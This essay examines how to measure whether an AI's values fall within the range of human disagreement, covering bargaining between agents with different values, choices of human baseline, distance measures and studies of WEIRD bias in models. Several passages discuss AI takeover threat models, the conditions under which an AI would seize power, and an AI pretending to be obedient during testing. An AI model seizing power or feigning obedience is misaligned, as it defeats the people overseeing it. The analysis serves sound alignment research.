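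Some philosophers believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if such facts exist, people are more likely to converge on the same beliefs after enough reflection, but the true morality might strike most people as alien, and they might not want to follow it. If there are no such facts, each person's conclusions depend on where they start and which arguments persuade them, so there is little reason to expect everyone to agree.

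Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to have a tangle of conflicting drives, with final goals that depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith notes that human minds seem to be like this too. People start closer to each other than to an AI, but nobody has shown how close two minds must start for reflection to lead them to the same values.

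### How far compromise can help

Ada and Ben could also share. In the original example, each values every additional unit as much as the last, so an even split gives each 50 percent of their maximum satisfaction. If each additional unit matters less than the last, they lose less by sharing. The table assumes that satisfaction grows with the square root of resources.

| Share of resources that goes to b | Ada's satisfaction | Ben's satisfaction |
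|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | 32% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% |

Diminishing returns let Ada help Ben at little loss to herself, but if she cares only about a, she still keeps everything. If she gives b a tenth of the weight she gives a, her best choice is to devote about 1 percent of the resources to b, and Ben gets 10 percent of his maximum. Without diminishing returns, the same concern would bring him nothing.

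People can strike even better bargains when their returns diminish at different rates. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other accessible galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are less confident that wealth by itself would make people share. Someone might want to keep collecting galaxies, or to have more of them than a rival. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return. Even so, thinking about trade and related questions made MacAskill more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, provided humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and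 now puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

### More people with other values

A bargain also requires Ben to have something to offer or some protection, so Carlsmith suggests that the alignment problem may be less about values than about the balance of power. People have never shared a single set of values, and they live together partly because laws, institutions and the power of others keep anyone from becoming a dictator. Hanson raised a related worry in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the risks of advanced AI. Ensuring that every AI has approved values might require somebody to control all the teams that build them, and he was wary of concentrating that much power.

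A commenter on Carlsmith's essay tests the argument against population growth. If every powerful newcomer with different values made our situation worse, each new generation would be bad for those already alive. Yet the commenter doubts he would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though his share of power would be ten times as large. For the same reason, he doubts he would be worse off if the 8 billion people shared the world with 72 billion AIs of human ability.

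A good objection to the idea that different values are harmful in themselves is that one person's share of the world's resources can fall to a tenth of what it was while the amount he has grows, provided total resources increase more than tenfold. Ada harms Ben because she controls the whole stock, whereas a newcomer who has to work, trade and obey the law doesn't harm him.

But the comparison assumes that the newcomers' power stays limited. Babies aren't born able to overpower everyone else. The commenter adds that things could go badly if AIs were warlike, weren't part of our culture, or naturally united against humans. Carlsmith similarly argues that many AIs with different values might balance each other's power and bargain successfully, but that humans would gain nothing if they were too weak to take part.

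### The people who would seize power

Comparing an AI with an average person may be a mistake if the concern is a takeover, because an average person doesn't try to take over the world. Tom Davidson makes this point in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He thinks current AIs behave better than people on average, but that we know much less about what future AIs will value. Perhaps only people and AIs with worse values would be willing to seize power.

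Even if an AI is better than people on average, an AI that seizes power may be worse than a person who does. Suppose people's goodness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while our guesses about an AI's goodness have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −1 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

Davidson thinks this view is too pessimistic about AI. An AI that seizes power might still have good goals, because whether it seizes power may depend more on its respect for rules than on its long-term goals. The people who would seize power may be unusually self-obsessed, vengeful or cruel. He also expects AIs to care about things that people understand, though he worries that future training will reward productivity more than kindness. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad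 than a human one. A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

### Safe AI without human values

Carlsmith returned to the subject in a 2025 essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a powerful agent would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible. He also thinks that AIs built with current methods may well have strange motivations. But he thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions safely, which need not be fit to rule the universe and can differ much more from people without causing a disaster.

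Carlsmith thinks an AI's decision about whether to seize power depends on how satisfied it would be with its best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants what the power would bring. The standard fears are mostly about the last of these. Carlsmith puts more weight on the second, and wants AIs that refuse to seize power in the way an honest person refuses to lie, without first calculating whether lying would be to their advantage.

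An AI could be very close to human values and still fail this test. Carlsmith argues that an AI with exactly the right long-term goals, and nothing holding it back, would have a reason to take over to achieve them. Similarly, even if Ada valued a and b exactly as Ben did, she would have a reason to take control of the shared resources if she thought she would manage them better. But an AI with quite alien tastes could be safe if it reliably turned down chances to take control. Carlsmith compares such an AI to software that recognises images in unhuman ways and makes mistakes no person would make, but is still reliable enough for practical use.

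Carlsmith discusses weaknesses in the plan. An AI that refuses to lie but is determined to achieve a long-term goal may find a way to gain power without lying. The behavior of an AI with strange motivations is also harder to predict in new situations, and an AI might pretend to be obedient during testing. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange drives. He wants people to move quickly to a safer arrangement if they do rely on early versions of such systems.

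## Which people and which questions should set the scale

An AI's values can be within the range of disagreement in one group of people and outside it in another. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Geoffrey Miller argues that people don't share values at any level of social organisation above the individual, so it will be very hard to align an AI with "humans in general". Anyone who measures an AI against human disagreement has a similar problem, because they have to decide whose disagreement counts.

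### One AI and six groups

Suppose living adults average 0 on some value, such as tolerance of unconventional lives, with a standard deviation of 1, and an AI scores 1. The table compares this AI with six groups of people, using invented scores for the groups.

| Human baseline | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living adults | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| National averages | 0 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
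| The AI's users | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Hired annotators | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| People a century ago | −1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| People after reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The second row holds if a fifth of the variance lies between countries, and the third if everyone below the average has stopped using the AI. The AI is the same in every row, but it falls comfortably inside the human range on two baselines and well outside it on two others.

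### All living people

The best argument for including everyone when measuring human disagreement is that an AI used around the world affects nearly everyone. This baseline also gives researchers the least freedom to choose a comparison that makes the AI look good. The main objection is that the range is so wide that an AI's place within it may mean little, since it includes people whose values horrify almost everyone else.

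The effect of including people without empathy depends on how the scale is defined. Suppose they make up 1 percent of a sample of 1,000, and their concern for others is on average five standard deviations below everyone else's. Including them raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.12, so the typical distance between two people grows by only 12 percent and the ratio changes little. But if the human range is defined as everything between the two most extreme people, these ten people extend its lower end from about three standard deviations below the average to more than five, and an AI with no empathy would count as human-like.

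Leaving these people out also has a drawback. They are human, and a researcher who removes people for having bad values is judging values while claiming only to measure them. However, a society can cope with a few callous people because others outnumber and restrain them, and an AI that advises millions may face no such restraint.

It seems better to keep everyone in the data and report the AI's percentile than to compromise by trimming the extremes, because any cut-off would be arbitrary. In the example, an AI as callous as the average member of the callous group would be more callous than 99.5 percent of people, so its percentile would show that it is extreme. Researchers who did want to trim could follow *PolyAlign* (2026), which trains models to write more as people do and treats the 10th to 90th percentile of human responses as the normal range for each feature of the writing.

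### National averages

Differences between national averages are a reasonable scale for judging the complaint that a chatbot has Western values, and for judging an AI that millions of people consult, since it can influence a whole country. But most citizens would count as foreign on this scale, because their values differ from their own country's average by more than national averages differ from each other.

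The result also depends on which countries are compared. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that people in more WEIRD countries have higher ideals of happiness, even after accounting for their actual happiness. An AI that treated happiness as the main aim of life would therefore look more typical when compared with people in WEIRD countries than with people elsewhere. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models' answers were closest to those of the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and farthest from those of Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. An average over all these countries would not show an Egyptian user how far the models' answers are from Egypt's.

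### The AI's own users

Users have a strong claim to set the standard because they live with the AI's answers and have seen many of them. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned feedback from people who had talked to chatbots into 23,763 test items covering 74 countries and regions. The feedback comes from PRISM, which had only 1,500 participants, or about 20 per country on average. PRISM included census-matched samples from the United States and Britain, so most other countries must have had fewer.

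The main objection is that users select themselves. If people who dislike an AI's values stop using it, those who remain will be closer to the AI. In the table, this alone lowers the ratio from 1.00 to 0.75. A company's AI could therefore score as steadily more "human-like" only because the company was losing customers. PRISM recruited its participants, so it avoids this problem. A baseline of users also leaves out people who never use an AI but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose letters it reads.

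### Hired annotators

Annotators are the most practical baseline because they can judge the same items as the model, and can judge some of them twice to show how consistent they are with themselves. But annotators are rarely typical of the public. In the MT-Bench study and *TaP*, for example, most or all of them were graduate students.

Recruiting in more countries doesn't solve this. For *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries, using the cultural fixation index to compare people of high and low socioeconomic status. In 70 percent of the countries, highly educated people were significantly closer culturally to the United States than people with little education. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) gives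 the example of Russia, where people with little education were culturally very distant from Americans but those with a university degree were much closer.

Educated people were also closer to Western Europe and other English-speaking countries, but not significantly closer to China, Russia or India. Income and self-reported status didn't show the same pattern. The study doesn't prove that schooling changes people's values, because people who already hold such values may stay in education longer, but the cause doesn't matter for a human baseline.

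White and Muthukrishna say that researchers recruit university students and online workers too often, and annotators often come from the same groups. A pool of graduates from Nairobi, São Paulo and Toronto may therefore look global but miss much of the difference between those places. In a York University announcement, *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026), White warns that cultural bias may persist even when participants come from non-Western countries.

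An educated pool affects the ratio in two ways. Its average is closer to WEIRD values, as are many language models, so the models look more human. If the pool is also less varied, people are closer to each other and the models look less human. In the table, the smaller spread alone would raise the ratio from 1.00 to 1.06, but adding the shift in the average lowers it to 0.81. The shift may well matter more in practice, since White stresses that educated people still differ a great deal from each other.

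Researchers can partly correct for this by recruiting people with different levels of education in each country, or by weighting their answers. If 70 percent of a population but only 20 percent of annotators lack a degree, each of those annotators should count 3.5 times. Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people, so it is better to recruit more people without degrees. The test also risks being circular if a company trains a model on the choices of the same pool of annotators, because a good score then mainly shows that the training worked.

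### People of the past and people after reflection

People alive today share some of the assumptions of their time, so their values may be a narrow sample of what humans can value. Including people from past centuries would correct for this. But nobody surveyed them, and most records come from a literate minority or from outside observers. Many ordinary people in the past also accepted things that most people now condemn, such as slavery.

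Even a few decades can change the scale. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared 40 values in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had grown apart on values such as the importance of teaching children religious faith. As countries move further apart, an AI whose values stay the same can look less foreign by comparison.

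*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) covers smaller matters, such as whether it is appropriate to sing on a bus. Over about 20 years, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most of them. An AI that learned social norms from older texts might therefore seem slightly odd in 2023, even if its behavior would have been ordinary in 2003.

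One reason to measure disagreement among people after they have reflected is that their present answers include mistakes they would want to correct. Someone who opposes a policy because of a false rumour would probably not want an AI to copy that opposition. But nobody knows whether reflection would bring people's views closer together. If it did, the baseline would shrink and an AI could fall outside it, while the same AI could end up well inside if people's views drifted apart. Researchers can partly test this by asking people again after they have heard the best opposing arguments, but an hour of discussion is a poor substitute for years of thought.

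For an AI that serves the public, the most defensible main baseline is probably a representative sample of individual adults wherever it operates, including people who don't use it. Comparing the AI with national averages can show whether its values are closer to those of some countries than others. Annotators alone are a weak basis for claims about human values in general.

### Questions on which everyone agrees

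Even a perfect sample of people can't make up for poorly chosen questions. Survey researchers usually want to know how people differ, and a question that everyone answers the same way is useless for that purpose. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* notes that large international surveys regularly ask about contentious issues such as abortion and homosexuality, while everyday norms have received less attention. Preference tasks have a similar bias, because a model would learn little from people's choices between a helpful answer and an obviously monstrous one.

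The everyday norms study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 kinds of behaviour in ten situations. Societies differed relatively little and ranked the behaviours in a similar order. People widely agreed, for instance, that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. At least 55 percent of the participants were students, which could have made societies look more alike than they are, although students and non-students hardly differed on the study's main measure of moral values.

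People also broadly agree on some weightier matters. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. The accounts came from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was among the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who reportedly admired open theft because it showed dominance, though seven other passages described them as valuing respect for property.

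Curry and colleagues see this as supporting David Hume, who thought some moral principles were universal, over John Locke, who thought almost every one was rejected by some society. But the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and coders initially agreed poorly on which passages were about fairness. The study also doesn't show that societies give these values the same weight. The researchers found nine cases in which helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group, and people who value both can still choose differently.

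An average over many questions can hide an AI's rejection of values that everyone shares. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions about whether various acts are acceptable. People split 60 to 40 on 90 of them, and everyone condemns the acts in the other ten, such as torturing children for fun. Two random people disagree on 43.2 questions on average. An AI that sides with the majority on every divided question but approves of five of the acts that everyone condemns disagrees with a random person on only 41 questions on average. Its ratio is therefore 0.95, and it passes the test.

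Scoring the questions on which everyone agrees separately from the rest would reveal where an AI departs from that agreement. But people's distance from each other on these questions is zero, so dividing the AI's distance from people by it makes any departure infinite, and the ratio can't show how serious a departure is. If everyone condemned torture and also found it senseless to read a newspaper at the cinema, an AI that disagreed about either would get the same score. Researchers therefore need to judge for themselves how much each departure matters.

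Questions with a universal answer also need many trials, because an AI may depart from that answer only rarely. An AI that gives the universal answer 300 times in a row could still depart from it about 1 percent of the time. For an AI with millions of users, that could mean tens of thousands of bad answers.

Survey writers may never think of some important questions. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* examines traditional societies' lists of acts that bring divine punishment and questions whether modern theories of morality cover everything these societies cared about. A questionnaire based on those theories would share any gaps.

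### Ordinary values in a strange combination

An AI can hold an ordinary position on every value and still have a combination of positions that few people have. Suppose it is 1.5 standard deviations from the average person on each of ten uncorrelated values. If people's positions follow bell curves, the AI is within the middle 87 percent of people on every value. But its squared distance from the average person across all ten values is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5, compared with an average of 10 for people, and only about 1.3 percent of people are farther from the average than the AI is.

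Requiring an AI to be ordinary on every value would be a mistake, because most people are unusual on at least one. Only 24 percent of people would fall within the middle 87 percent on all ten values. With the range *PolyAlign* uses for writing, the 10th to 90th percentile, only 11 percent would.

Real values are correlated, and this makes some combinations far stranger than others. Suppose religious devotion and respect for tradition correlate at 0.8. One agent is 1.5 standard deviations above the average on both, and another is equally far above it on devotion but equally far below it on tradition. Their plain squared distances from the average are the same, 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For positions x and y and a correlation r, its square is

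(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

| Devotion | Tradition | Plain squared distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | People at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 | About 1 in 77,000 |

Most comparisons use plain distances, which don't capture this difference. *Do LLMs Have Values?* takes correlations into account when it compares the shapes of human and model populations. But it measures the gap between their averages as a plain distance, and that gap makes up most of the total. A model with a common mixture of values and one with a mixture that almost nobody has could therefore get similar scores.

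People's mixtures of values are also hard to sum up in a single theme. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) cites research in which up to 53 percent of people had no single dominant value. A strange combination isn't necessarily bad. For example, someone devout who cares little for tradition may be a reformer. But it can be a concern, because values often restrain each other. Strong ambition is less worrying in someone who also cares about rules and other people's approval, and a test of ambition alone can't detect whether those restraints are present.

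### The same answers from different pictures of the world

Two minds can also give the same answers while understanding the matter differently. Oktar and colleagues give the example of Galileo and Pope Urban VIII, who disagreed about whether the Sun or the Earth was the centre of the universe but would have given similar dates for the next eclipse.

More observations don't always help to decide between theories. Stars look the same size all year round. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre expected this, because it would always be equally far from the stars. Those who put the Sun at the centre expected it too, because they thought the stars were too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. The cycle of Venus was more useful, because the two groups made different predictions about it.

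The same can happen with policies. In another of their examples, one person thinks that scientific research produces vaccines, and another thinks that profit-seeking companies do. If each trusts the institution they have in mind, both may support compulsory vaccination. A scandal at a drug company might then change only the second person's mind. An AI and a person might similarly both say that lying is wrong, the person because it betrays trust and the AI because people dislike being lied to. They would disagree about a lie that nobody could discover.

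Training on human feedback can make such differences harder to find. Oktar and colleagues point out that it rewards a model for giving answers people agree with, which needn't change how the model represents the subject. In the worst case, a model could be radically different from people but no longer give answers that reveal it. A low ratio after such training is therefore weaker evidence of shared values than the same ratio in a model without it.

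People's concepts also vary. Research that Oktar and colleagues cite suggests that a population holds 10 to 30 variants of a common concept, even for familiar animals. Researchers could therefore build a human baseline for representations too. They could ask people and an AI to rate the similarity of acts such as lying, stealing and breaking a promise, then compare the patterns in their ratings. This would reveal some differences that ordinary questions miss, but the ratings are still answers, and a model could learn to imitate them.

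### Measuring a difference and approving of it

Whether an AI's values fall within the human range doesn't determine whether they are good or bad. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, someone who condemned it would have been far from the average view. Wedgwood and colleagues use "alignment" to mean closeness to survey answers, without taking a position on whether closer is better.

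Others treat closeness as a goal. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) starts from the view that AI should account for people's fundamentally different values, and it tries to make the distribution of a model's answers match the distribution of people's answers. Part of the case for this is fairness. If a few companies decide which values are correct, billions of people who had no say will get advice based on those values.

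The case against matching an AI's values to a country's opinion appears in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025). One World Values Survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand, 91 percent of people answered "never", compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. An AI that matched Tajik opinion would give an answer other than "never" about three times out of four.

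Zhou and colleagues had five older models answer the survey and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in different countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. The second column below shows how strongly a model's resemblance to a country was associated with that country being Western (0 means no relationship). The columns after it show the share of answers judged to violate each document.

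| Model | Link with Western countries | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

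The paper concludes that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the model whose values were closest to those of Western countries, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than both Qwen and BLOOM under the Southeast Asian declaration. It also agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Five models are too few to show that AI models with more WEIRD values have more respect for human rights.

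Some of the violations are doubtful too. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer describes an abuse without approving of it. The two researchers who checked a sample by hand disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference.

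Still, the study uses a standard that doesn't depend on what most people think, and the Tajik example shows why one is needed. But that standard is hard to justify. In 1947, a year before the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association argued that what one society considers a human right may seem antisocial to another people, or to the same people at a different time.

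Even a value that everyone shares could be mistaken. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what it would mean for AI if the evolutionary origins of human values gave us reason to doubt them. For example, evolution might have made nearly everyone favour their own relatives because this helped to spread genes, whether or not it is morally right. An AI that gave strangers' children the same weight as its user's would then be outside the human range on family loyalty, but we could not tell from its distance whether the AI or the humans were mistaken.
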